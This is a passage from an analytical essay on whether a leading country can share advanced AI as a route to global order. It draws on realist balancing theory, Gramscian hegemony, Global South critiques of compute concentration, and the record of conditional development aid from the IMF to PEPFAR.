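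The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is better evidence against Ikenberry. France, Germany and Russia opposed it, and the Security Council did not authorise it, but the United States invaded anyway. In Layne's view, the invasion destroyed the belief that Washington mainly wanted to preserve the existing order. The institutions made the war diplomatically harder, since the United States had to do without some of its usual partners, but they could not prevent it.

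Even so, France and Germany did not form a military alliance against the United States. They obstructed it through diplomacy and international law, which scholars call soft balancing. In 2009, France rejoined NATO's military command after 43 years outside it. American allies could evidently believe that Washington had abused its power and still prefer to stay under its protection.

States that feared an American attack behaved differently. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty two months before the invasion of Iraq and tested a bomb in 2006. Its nuclear programme was much older than the Iraq crisis, but the invasion gave North Korea another reason to continue it.

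China's slower response has been the most important. In March 1996, when China was firing missiles into the waters off Taiwan, President Clinton sent two aircraft-carrier groups to the area, and China could do little in response. It then spent decades building missiles, submarines and ships that would make such a move dangerous. By 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China was spending about $314 billion a year on its military, nearly a third as much as the United States. Some of this buildup would have happened anyway, because China's fast-growing economy let it buy more of everything. But its choice of weapons suggests that American power was a large part of the reason for the buildup.

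China's neighbours have not joined it against the United States. Japan announced in 2022 that it would raise defence spending to 2% of GDP, mainly out of concern about China. So after 1991, the two states with most reason to fear American power balanced against it, while most others balanced against those two.

Waltz admitted that his theory could predict that a balance of power would return, but not when. That makes the prediction hard to disprove and of little use to someone planning for the next five years of AI development. Defenders of the entente strategy can fairly say that a decade or two without a serious challenger would be long enough for their purposes.

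The years after 1991 are nevertheless an awkward model for a permanent arrangement, because American generosity helped to end that period. The United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 and gave its factories access to American customers and technology. Gilpin had expected something like this, since he thought a hegemon's lead erodes as its technology spreads. An AI leader that shared as freely might lose its lead in the same way. To make the post-1991 order permanent, it would have to withhold the kind of benefit that made that order attractive to China, as chip controls already do.

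### A lead that nobody can balance

Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism", by which he means that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Academic realists would mostly accept the first claim but disagree about the second. In a 2018 book chapter, Maurizio Tinnirello used Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism to argue that great powers would pursue AI as a route to global hegemony. The theory explains why a country would want the lead, but also why its rivals would try to stop it. Layne starts from similar premises but wants the United States to practise restraint.

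A moderate lead in AI might bring the disadvantages of dominance without much control over other states. The United States was as far ahead of its rivals in the 1990s as it has ever been, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Similarly, a one-year lead in AI would not by itself let it make China adopt American safety rules. China would still have time to respond by copying American models, stealing their designs, investing more or enlarging its nuclear arsenal.

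The Stockholm institute's estimate of that arsenal rose from about 290 warheads in 2019 to 600 at the start of 2025. Many analysts think China is expanding it partly because it worries that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could one day make a small arsenal useless. If they are right, China is balancing against a capability that the United States doesn't yet have, and it might do the same with AI.

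A decisive advantage would be different, because it would put the leader beyond Wohlforth's point of no return, where balancing is pointless. Waltz's prediction would then fail permanently, but other countries could still be afraid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival sees a 40% chance that the leader will abuse its power, and that the rival would lose 100 if it did. The rival's expected loss is 40. If balancing means a certain loss of 20 but has a 60% chance of preventing the abuse, it saves 24 on average and is worthwhile. If the leader's advantage grows until balancing has only a 10% chance of success, it saves only 4, and the rival gives up even though it trusts the leader no more than before.

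While balancing still has a 60% chance of success, the leader can prevent it only by lowering the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse to below one in three. Wohlforth's argument is about states that are already dominant. The United States became dominant in 1991 without a final sprint, because its main rival collapsed. An AI leader would first have to get through the dangerous period that Katzke and Futerman describe.

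Nuclear weapons also helped to make American dominance tolerable. Layne cites the political scientist T. V. Paul, who argues that most other major powers did not fear conquest partly because they could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Russia and China could dislike American policy in the 1990s without fearing for their survival. A decisive advantage in AI would by definition remove that protection. Monteiro distinguishes countries that can deter the sole great power from those that cannot, and if one country had such an advantage, every other country would be in the second group.

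Realists would therefore be wrong about how other states respond to a leader's decisive advantage, but their reason for worrying about that advantage would be stronger than ever. Defenders could answer that the state holding unchecked power might still be benevolent, and that this is better than leaving the power to someone worse. But they could no longer cite a lack of resistance as evidence of benevolence, as Kagan did in 1998, when European governments could have spent more on defence and chose not to.

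Ikenberry's bargain would weaken at the same point. The United States had its own reasons to keep its promises after 1945, since it needed bases in Europe and Japan, and its allies could have drifted towards neutrality if it treated them badly. Under the entente strategy, the United States would need allies while it was gaining its lead, because they make the chips and the machines that produce them. Once it could build those machines itself and overpower any country that objected, the Netherlands and Japan would depend on its goodwill almost as much as China would.

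## Hegemony by consent and objections from the Global South

The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci asked why people so often support arrangements that give them the smaller share, whereas realists ask when states resist a stronger power. He worked on the question in Mussolini's prisons between 1929 and 1935. His answer gives critics of lead-then-share strategies an argument that applies even if the leader keeps every promise.

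### Consent and concessions

In Gramsci's sense, hegemony is predominance that works largely through the consent of the dominated. The dominant group keeps the police and the army in reserve but rarely needs them, because it makes concessions and persuades others that its interests are everyone's. Teachers, priests and journalists spread this view, often sincerely. Gramsci thought a leading group would make economic sacrifices but wouldn't give up its control of the decisive part of the economy.

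In the 1880s, for example, the German chancellor Bismarck gave industrial workers health insurance, accident insurance and old-age pensions while banning socialist organisations. The workers gained real protection, but employers kept control of the factories and the emperor kept control of the state.

Robert Cox, who had spent 25 years at the International Labour Organization, applied Gramsci's idea to world politics in two articles from 1981 and 1983. He argued that a dominant state becomes hegemonic only if it creates an order that most other states, or at least their ruling classes, find compatible with their own interests. By this standard, he counted Britain as hegemonic from 1845 to 1875 and the United States from 1945 to 1965, but no country in between.

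Cox thought international institutions were important for winning consent. Their rules suit the leading state but look universal, and the institutions recruit talented people from poorer countries and absorb hostile ideas. His example of an absorbed idea was "self-reliance", which began as a demand that poor countries run their own development independently of the world economy. Development agencies then adopted the word for do-it-yourself welfare programmes that left the world economy as it was.

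On this view, a leader dominates partly by sharing. Aschenbrenner's 2024 plan fits Gramsci's description closely, because the coalition would share a great deal but keep superintelligence for itself.

American officials sometimes describe sharing in similar terms. In *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, an opinion piece for Fox Business, Ratna reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at a press conference in New Delhi in February 2026, "We want to share the great American technology stack with the world." By Ratna's account, Kratsios added that leadership in AI would depend partly on whose systems became the default. This reasoning resembles Cox's account of hegemony, though Kratsios evidently saw nothing sinister in it.

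If concessions are the price of consent, a country with a decisive advantage would have little reason to make them.

### What would count against the theory

Followers of Gramsci can fit almost any outcome to their theory of hegemony. They can read a leader's refusal to share AI as open domination, and its sharing as a way to win consent. They can also take anger in poor countries as a sign that those countries have noticed the domination, and approval as a sign that it is working. Cox himself compared hegemony to a pillow that absorbs blows until the attacker finds it comfortable to lie on.

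Gramsci's limit on concessions makes the theory easier to test, because the theory would be wrong about a leader that willingly gave up what was essential. In AI, this might mean giving other countries control of enough chips to train frontier models without permission, or a binding vote on how the coalition uses its own models. The theory would also poorly describe countries that could refuse the leader's terms without losing much, since their agreement would look more like ordinary trade.

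The historical evidence is mixed. Western Europe recovered with American help and then created Airbus, which broke an American monopoly in aircraft, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*. This counts against the view that a hegemon never gives up an important industry, although Western Europe still relied on American weapons for its defence. Bismarck's concessions failed to win consent, and the Social Democrats' share of the vote rose to about 20% in 1890 and 35% in 1912.

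An American offer to share AI is therefore weak evidence of either generosity or domination. Better evidence is what the United States would keep and what would happen to a country that refused.

### The colonial comparison

Other critics compare the AI industry with colonial rule. In "Decolonial AI" (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac use the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlasted the colonies. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so part of this criticism came from inside the industry. The paper criticises companies for testing products where the law protects people least, and cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried out its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. It also criticises "AI for good" projects in which outsiders decide what poor countries need, which could apply to many plans for benefit-sharing.

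Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias coined a narrower term, "data colonialism", and developed it in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that technology companies treat human life as a raw material free for the taking, as empires once treated land. They compare terms of service to the Requerimiento, a 1513 declaration that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it. They don't claim that collecting data is as violent as conquest. They apply the term to Chinese companies as well as American ones, and to users in rich countries as well as poor ones. This makes the idea more consistent but less useful for explaining why poor countries in particular lose out.

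The American journalist Karen Hao comes closest to the argument about lead-then-share strategies in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. She argues that AI companies resemble empires because they claim resources that aren't theirs, exploit workers and control what researchers can learn. She says they also present themselves as a good empire that must be strong enough to defeat an evil one. Amodei makes a similar case for keeping the lead over the Chinese Communist Party. The resemblance doesn't show that he is wrong, because a rival can be dangerous even if an AI company benefits from saying so.

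All three works combine complaints about extraction, dependence and the lack of a vote. The complaints are easier to judge separately because they need different evidence and have different remedies.

### Labour, data and minerals

The strongest evidence of extraction concerns labour. In January 2023, TIME reported that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, a contractor called Sama, $12.50 an hour for their work. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. The pay was therefore ordinary by local standards, but the work was unusually harmful, and several workers said it had scarred them mentally.

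Critics object that companies took people's writing without permission or payment, but also that AI works badly in many languages because companies collected too little data in them. Both complaints are reasonable if people mainly want a say in how companies use their language. Hao praises Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built its own speech recognition from recordings that Māori speakers volunteered, and kept control of the data.

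The argument about minerals is weaker. Miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo, often working in terrible conditions, produce most of the world's cobalt, but most of it goes into batteries and they would dig it up without AI. Hao also made a serious mistake about water. She wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, would use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. The blogger Andy Masley pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and Hao acknowledged an error in the units.

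A generous leader could remedy much of this by paying workers more, buying licences for data and compensating the places that supply water and minerals. Dependence would be harder to remedy, because a country that relies on free access to American AI is more exposed to American decisions.

### Who has the computing power

Aditya Vashistha, who teaches computing at Cornell University, argues in the TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. The main figures he cites, as reported in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), appear below next to the two countries' share of the world's population.

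| | United States and China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **New AI computing capacity, 2022 to June 2026** | 82% | 18% |
| **Electricity used by data centres, 2024** | 70% | 30% |
| **Researchers publishing at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 2025 (by employer)** | 75% | 25% |
| **World population** | 21% | 79% |

The first row combines two very unequal countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the source of the estimate, the United States received 72% of the new capacity and China about 10%, including the chips China made itself. The rest of the world received 18%, almost twice China's share. Per person, the United States received about 75 times as much as the rest of the world, and China only about two and a half times as much. "Bipolar" fairly describes the race to build the best models, but computing power is mostly American. The poorest countries have much less than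 the 18% suggests, because that figure includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states.

Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies.

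In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) sorted countries by the chips that public cloud companies keep there. "Compute North" countries have chips suitable for training AI, "Compute South" countries have chips better suited to running it, and "Compute Desert" countries have neither. A later count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 132 of 225 groups of cloud data centres, spread across 33 countries. Nine of those countries had only chips for running AI. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The count leaves out private data centres and government supercomputers, so some "desert" countries do have AI chips.

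A hospital in Nairobi can still use AI that runs in Virginia, but it can't be sure access will continue. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and other services, although India had imposed no such sanctions. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. A similar cutoff would do much more harm to a poor country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on one foreign company's AI.

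### What governments ask for

Governments of the Global South have asked for both technology and influence. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI that called for countries to share technology and knowledge and for the United Nations to lead global governance (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). President Lula of Brazil said AI must not become "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

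At their next summit, in New Delhi in September 2026, BRICS leaders called for wider access to AI and for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke about institutions more generally. allAfrica's *BRICS Summit Backs Stronger Global South Voice* (2026) reports that he wanted developing countries to move from "rule-taker" to "rule-shaper".

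The G77, a group of 134 developing countries, rejected "technological monopolies" in a 2023 declaration in Havana. African governments have put more emphasis on funding. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa.

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first global AI summit in the series to be held in the Global South. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, which favours sharing AI's benefits widely. But its principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) points out, so no government can use the declaration to insist on a share.

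The United Nations has gone further in giving poorer countries a voice. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, and a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform it. Neither can make binding rules, and both are limited to non-military AI. The United States still objected. In September Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

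Kratsios was in New Delhi offering to share American technology that same month. The United States was therefore offering its products while refusing even a weak form of shared authority over AI, which is better evidence for Gramsci's theory than the offer alone. O'Keefe's plan avoids part of this criticism because it includes common rules, but it isn't American policy.

The governments asking for a vote have interests of their own. BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) lists democracy among the group's values, but its members include authoritarian governments such as those of China, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Giving these governments a vote in an international body would not necessarily give their people any influence.

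China is also seeking consent. CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026) reports that Xi used the New Delhi summit to propose an open-source AI community. In the summit's final text, reproduced in *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), the leaders endorsed "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a phrase Chinese officials had long used for their Belt and Road programme of foreign investment. Cox would have seen this as a rising power getting others to adopt its vocabulary. The argument that American sharing is a bid for hegemony applies equally to Chinese sharing.

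### Scholars on autonomy and agency

Scholars and former officials tend to be less interested in which bloc is better. Golok Kumar Simili, former chief technology officer at India's foreign ministry, expects several competing systems to emerge. He says in Debroy (2026), *AI World Order Should Move Past US-China Binary*, that it matters more whether developing countries can help shape the technologies and rules that will affect them.

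Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that most countries can't achieve full independence, but that they needn't depend on the United States or China either. *Digital swing states* recommends that India, France and Japan pool talent, research money and computing power, so that they could credibly threaten to switch suppliers and demand technology with fewer conditions. But most African countries have much less to pool, and a partnership between three large economies wouldn't necessarily share with them.

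Some critics of colonialism object to comparing so many other things to it. In "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor" (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land, and that people who use the word for other reforms make that demand easier to ignore. The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues in *Against Decolonisation* (2022) that scholars who find colonialism everywhere overlook Africans' ability to adopt foreign ideas for their own reasons.

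Táíwò's objection applies to some of the writing about AI companies, though neither work is about them. Colonial governments taxed people without their consent, forced them to work and shot those who rebelled. A Kenyan who takes a badly paid labelling job has few good choices, but can resign. The comparison with empire is more useful for finding abuses than for measuring how bad they are. Critics can drop the comparison and keep their evidence about wages, cloud services and votes.

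### Choosing between two suppliers

Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that African developers often choose AI models on practical grounds: price, access and how freely they can adapt them. Many use Chinese models because they can download and modify them without paying for each use. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, developers have published more than 150,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 83,000 of Google's models.

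Munga warns against reading this as support for China. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model, built it on Qwen but used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could work on phones. It also handled speech, which is useful where many people can't read. The developer could switch because both companies let anyone download their models and can't take back downloaded copies. But developers still need chips to train or run large models, and chips are much harder to get.

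Governments also accept offers from both sides. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The country had an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia, and record Chinese investment of $2.8 billion the year before. "We don't want this binary choice," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat. India had joined Pax Silica in February, seven months before it hosted the BRICS summit.

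A government's acceptance doesn't show what its people think. At a technology conference in Qatar in February 2025, an interviewer asked who agreed that America must win the AI war, and two people raised their hands, according to the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World (2025). Qatar had signed a five-year agreement that day with Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was on stage arguing for an American victory. A show of hands at a conference isn't a representative poll, but the government and the audience evidently saw the matter differently.

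These countries benefit from the rivalry as long as they can deal with both sides. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) argues that they are gaining choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. But the State Department told reporters that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively supporting "a competing vision for super intelligence". If Washington enforces this, Kazakhstan may have to give up one of its memberships, and its consent to the one it keeps will look less free.

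A successful entente strategy would weaken Kazakhstan's position further. It can ask for better terms today because it can turn to China. If China accepted the coalition's terms, Kazakhstan would have to negotiate with the coalition as its only supplier.

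## The record of conditional development aid

For about eighty years, poor countries have had to negotiate with a few rich ones for loans, food and medicine. Conditionality means making aid, loans or technology depend on the recipient's policies, including what it buys and from whom. Plans for sharing AI include versions of each main kind of conditionality.

| Kind of condition | What the recipient must do | Nearest AI proposal |
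|---|---|---|
| **Tied aid** | Spend the money on the donor's goods | The Trump administration's export package of American chips, models and software |
| **Policy condition** | Change its economic policy or laws | O'Keefe's rule that members regulate frontier AI at home |
| **Political condition** | Hold elections, or side with the donor | Amodei's entente strategy |
| **Safeguard** | Prevent theft or dangerous use | Aschenbrenner's limits on uses with military value |

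Amodei would offer benefits to other countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". On a literal reading, a government would have to back the coalition but would not have to become democratic. A friendly monarchy could qualify, while a democracy that preferred to stay neutral, as India often does, could miss out.

Amodei's reason for wanting some kind of condition is that American policymakers once expected free trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer, and it did not.

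### Tied aid

A government that receives tied aid has to buy from the donor's suppliers, even if others are cheaper. The Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation cites an estimate that this raises the cost of many goods and services by 15 to 30%, and the cost of food aid by more. At those prices, $100 of tied aid buys what $77 to $87 would buy on the open market.

The estimate comes from a review that the economist Catrinus Jepma wrote in 1991 for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so it is a poor guide to today's prices. In a 2005 study for the OECD, Edward Clay and colleagues found that shipping food from the donor country cost about 50% more than buying it locally.

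Tying aid also affects what donors pay for. A 2001 OECD brief, reproduced by Jersey's States Assembly, points out that tying favours projects that need expensive imported equipment or foreign experts over smaller ones aimed at poor people.

Donors tie less of their aid than they used to, at least officially. According to Oxfam America, the United States tied 68% of its aid in 2005 and 54% in 2006. OECD figures cited by the Oireachtas (2019), Ireland's parliament, show that donors together fully or partly tied almost 15% of about $106 billion in bilateral commitments in 2018. But Eurodad's *Strings still attached*, a report by a network of campaign groups, found that 52% of officially untied contracts went to firms in the donor's own country. It puts the real total of tied aid for 2018 at $32.3 billion or more. Some of those firms may have made the best bid, so that total probably includes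 contracts that cost the recipient nothing extra.

### Structural adjustment

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency. Since 1980 the World Bank has also made loans in return for economic reforms. These reforms, known as structural adjustment, usually include smaller budget deficits, freer trade and the sale of state companies.

The IMF pays in instalments so that it can stop if a government breaks its promises. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, describe three types of condition. A government must complete any prior actions before the first payment. It must then meet performance criteria, such as a limit on its deficit, to keep receiving money. Missing a structural benchmark, such as passing a banking law, does not automatically stop the loan.

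Countries usually borrow from the IMF when their economies are already in trouble, so a simple comparison with other countries would make the IMF look bad. Researchers have two main ways of dealing with this. One is matching, in which they compare each borrower with a similar country that did not borrow. Matching can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as a government's willingness to reform. The other is to use an instrumental variable, something that changes a country's chance of borrowing but doesn't affect its economy in any other way. The economist Valentin Lang, for example, used how much money the IMF had available to lend. This method fails if the variable does affect the economy in some other way.

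*IMF Programs and Economic Growth* (Balima and Sokolova, 2020) collected 994 estimates of how IMF programmes affect annual growth, drawn from 36 studies. The estimates averaged a gain of 0.36 percentage points, but the median was only 0.04 points, and the average falls to 0.21 if each study counts about equally. Estimates from papers with an IMF employee among the authors averaged 1.03 points.

Matching studies gave more favourable results than the rest. One of them, *Selection Bias and the Output Costs of IMF Programs*, found no harm to growth with any of its four methods. Balima and Sokolova suggest that matching may be more reliable because it doesn't need an instrumental variable, or that it may give a different answer because the countries most likely to borrow often have no match and are dropped.

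Fernández Salguero (2026) reanalysed the same data in *IMF Programs and Growth*. He objects that the 994 estimates are not independent, since many come from the same study and use the same countries. When he treated each study as a single result and assumed a moderate correlation among its estimates, the average effect was 0.095 points, with a confidence interval from −0.075 to 0.264. This leaves little support for the claim that the programmes reliably increase growth, though it doesn't prove that they have no effect, and the paper is a preprint by a single author.

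Neither analysis can separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of the money. Most of the studies measure the effect of a whole programme, and only eight of the 994 estimates measure what happened when governments complied with the conditions. Those eight were negative on average, but they are too few to be strong evidence.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office was more positive. Its *Growth and Adjustment in IMF-Supported Programs* (2021) concludes that programmes from 2008 to 2019 were better for growth than no programme would have been. But in about half of them, growth fell short of the initial forecast by at least half a percentage point. Health and education spending did not increase significantly, and efforts to protect poor people often fell short of their goals.

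Findings on the social effects of IMF programs differ largely by method. Fernández Salguero (2025) reviewed 53 studies in *The effects of International Monetary Fund programs*. A minority, often using matching, found no significant harm, while most of those using instrumental variables found greater inequality or worse health. He considers the instrumental-variable studies more reliable, although his 2026 paper warns that this method can fail too.

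Some of the alarming results are also hard to believe. The review includes an estimate of up to 90 extra deaths of children under five for every 1,000 births, about the same as the global under-five death rate in 1990. The evidence on education spending is more plausible but mixed. One study found that each additional structural condition reduced education spending, while another found that programmes increased both health and education spending in low-income countries.

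### Who gets lenient terms

Conditions have little effect if the lender doesn't enforce them. The economist Paul Collier complained that Kenya had sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in fifteen years. The Kenyan government knew that the Bank wanted to keep lending.

Donors are also lenient with countries they need. The best evidence comes from the United Nations Security Council, where ten of the fifteen members serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. Researchers can therefore compare the aid a country received before, during and after its term.

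In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) examined how American aid to developing countries changed when they joined and left the UN Security Council between 1946 and 2001. Aid rose by 59% on average when a country joined, though this result was only weakly significant. The increase was nearly 170% in the years when the Council was most in the news and essentially zero in the quietest years. Aid returned to roughly its earlier level after the country's term ended.

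UN Security Council members receive more aid in years when newspapers write more about them, a pattern that is hard to explain except as payment for votes. Their needs aren't greater in those years, and a country campaigning for a seat years in advance can't know whether its term will coincide with a war. The United States also cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

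The IMF seems to favour Council members too. Dreher and his co-authors studied 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008, and found that members received about two and a half fewer conditions than other borrowers, out of an average of about eight. This count doesn't measure how harsh each condition is, but they also cite Randall Stone's finding that countries important to the United States received weaker punishment for breaking loan conditions.

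*Buying Votes and International Organizations* suggests why Washington might use the IMF to do favours for other countries. The United States can openly give aid to a popular ally, but a favour to a country that American voters distrust is easier to hide if it goes through an international organisation.

A coalition that shared AI would face the same temptation. It might overlook repression in a country with cheap electricity for data centres or a useful vote at the UN. Under Amodei's wording, this wouldn't break the coalition's own rule, because the country would be supporting the coalition.

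### The Marshall Plan and EU membership

The United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, mostly as grants. In return, governments agreed to stabilise their currencies and lower trade barriers with each other. They also had to set aside an equal amount of their own money and get American approval for how they spent it.

These terms were intrusive, but the recipients had a say in the plan. Secretary of State George Marshall had asked the Europeans to draw it up themselves, and they formed an organisation that recommended how to divide the aid.

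In a 1991 paper, the economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen called the Marshall Plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme. The aid came to less than 3% of the recipients' national income, which they thought was too little to explain the recovery directly. They gave more credit to the market reforms the aid encouraged. The historian Alan Milward doubted that the plan mattered that much, because European industry was already recovering in 1947. Europe also had skilled workers and experienced officials, which many later IMF borrowers lacked.

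The Marshall Plan is also the closest precedent for using aid to build a coalition. The Soviet Union walked out of talks on the plan in July 1947 and made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay away. Before Italy's election in April 1948, Marshall warned that a Communist victory would end American aid. The aid strengthened Western Europe and its ties to the United States, but deepened the division of the continent. An offer to share AI could similarly strengthen the democratic coalition without bringing China closer to accepting the terms.

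The best evidence that political conditions work comes from the European Union. In 1993 its leaders announced that former communist countries could join if they had stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply EU law. Frank Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz studied 36 neighbouring countries from 1988 to 2004 and found that the prospect of membership was strongly associated with democratic progress, while lesser rewards, such as partnership agreements, had no reliable effect.

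The EU may have offered membership mainly to countries that would have reformed anyway. Slovakia is harder to explain that way. In 1997 the EU left it out of the first group of countries to begin membership talks, largely because of how its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, treated the opposition. Mečiar lost power after the 1998 election, the new government made rapid reforms, and Slovakia joined in 2004 with the countries that had started earlier. Slovak voters had other reasons to vote him out, but EU membership gave his opponents a popular goal.

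The EU's influence weakened once it had delivered the reward of membership. Hungary joined in 2004. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's government took control of much of the media and reduced the independence of the courts. The EU didn't freeze a large part of Hungary's funding until 2022.

### PEPFAR

George W. Bush started the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) in 2003. It pays for HIV treatment and prevention, mostly in Africa. Its conditions mainly concern how clinics and charities use the money, and Oxfam America lists it among the American programmes that provide untied aid.

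Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its work with 18 other African countries. In 2003 the two groups had almost the same adult death rates, 8.3 and 8.5 per 1,000 people a year. By 2008 the rate had fallen to 4.1 in the PEPFAR countries and 6.9 in the others. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that adults in the PEPFAR countries had 16% lower odds of dying and estimated that the programme had prevented about 740,000 deaths. The United States did not choose the nine countries at random, so other causes may account for some of the difference.

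PEPFAR saved many lives, but one of its conditions apparently contributed nothing to this. Congress reserved part of the prevention money for programmes that promoted sexual abstinence and faithfulness. Nathan Lo, Anita Lowe and Bendavid examined surveys from 22 African countries and found no sign that the $1.4 billion the United States spent on these programmes had changed risky sexual behaviour.

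PEPFAR also saved an estimated $323 million between 2005 and 2008 by replacing most brand-name drugs with generic versions, often from India.

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid. It soon made an exception for life-saving HIV treatment, but many clinics had already closed or lost staff, even though their patients had not broken any condition of the aid.

### Why some conditions worked

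A simple inequality helps to explain why the EU changed Slovakia's policies when the World Bank couldn't change Kenya's. Suppose that meeting a condition costs a government *c* and that the reward is worth *R*. Let *p* be the chance of receiving the reward if the government complies, and *r* the chance of receiving it anyway if the government refuses. Complying is worthwhile only if

(*p* − *r*)*R* > *c*

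For example, suppose a government values the reward at 30 and loses 10 by complying. If a candidate for EU membership has an 80% chance of joining if it reforms and none if it doesn't, reform brings an expected gain of 24, well above the 10 it loses. A borrower that the United States needs might have a 90% chance of getting its loan if it reforms and a 70% chance if it doesn't. Reform then brings an expected gain of only 6, less than the 10 it would lose, so it takes the loan without reforming.

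A country therefore has to believe both that it will get the reward if it meets the conditions and that it won't if it doesn't. Turkey had the opposite problem from Kenya. It made major reforms after becoming a candidate for EU membership in 1999, but the reforms slowed once French and German leaders made clear that they didn't want it to join. Their opposition had lowered *p* in the inequality.

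Ownership, meaning that a government wants the reform for its own reasons, lowers *c*. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson studied 220 World Bank reform programmes and found that domestic political factors, such as whether the government was elected and how long it had been in power, predicted success. The Bank's own efforts, such as the number of conditions it set, made no clear difference. The IMF's evaluators also found in their case studies that government ownership of the strategy was important. Giving recipients a say in the terms probably helps for the same reason, as it did under the Marshall Plan.

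Ownership is a problem for supporters of conditions, however, because a condition may add little if the government already wants the reform. The donor could have given it the money without one.

Competition between donors has weakened conditions on aid, just as having two suppliers lets Kazakhstan ask for better terms. Diego Hernandez found that the World Bank attached about 15% fewer conditions to its loans to African countries for every 1% increase in the Chinese aid they received. The political scientist Thad Dunning found that Western aid was associated with democracy in Africa only after the Cold War, when dictators could no longer threaten to turn to Moscow.

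This supports the part of Amodei's plan that would isolate China. But competition with the Soviet Union had also given rich countries a reason to be generous. Their aid fell from 0.33% of national income in 1992 to 0.22% in 1997, partly because budgets were tight and probably also because they had lost their rival. A coalition that had defeated its rival might also become less generous.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

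In two respects, the record of aid is a good guide to what might happen with AI:

- Strategic value is likely to count for more than principle. In May 2025 the United States reached a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, import large numbers of advanced chips. The Trump administration had never promised to reserve AI for democracies, so it broke no promise, but a coalition that had made one would feel the same attraction to Gulf money and electricity.
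- Conditions will probably work best where governments already want what the coalition asks for. A country worried about AI-assisted terrorism has its own reasons to adopt O'Keefe's safety rules. Few governments have such a direct interest in another coalition's plan to promote democracy.

In other respects AI differs from aid:

- A supplier can cut off remote access to AI at once, whereas a donor can stop paying for a road but can't take back the part it has built. This would make conditions easier to enforce, except on models that a country has already downloaded.
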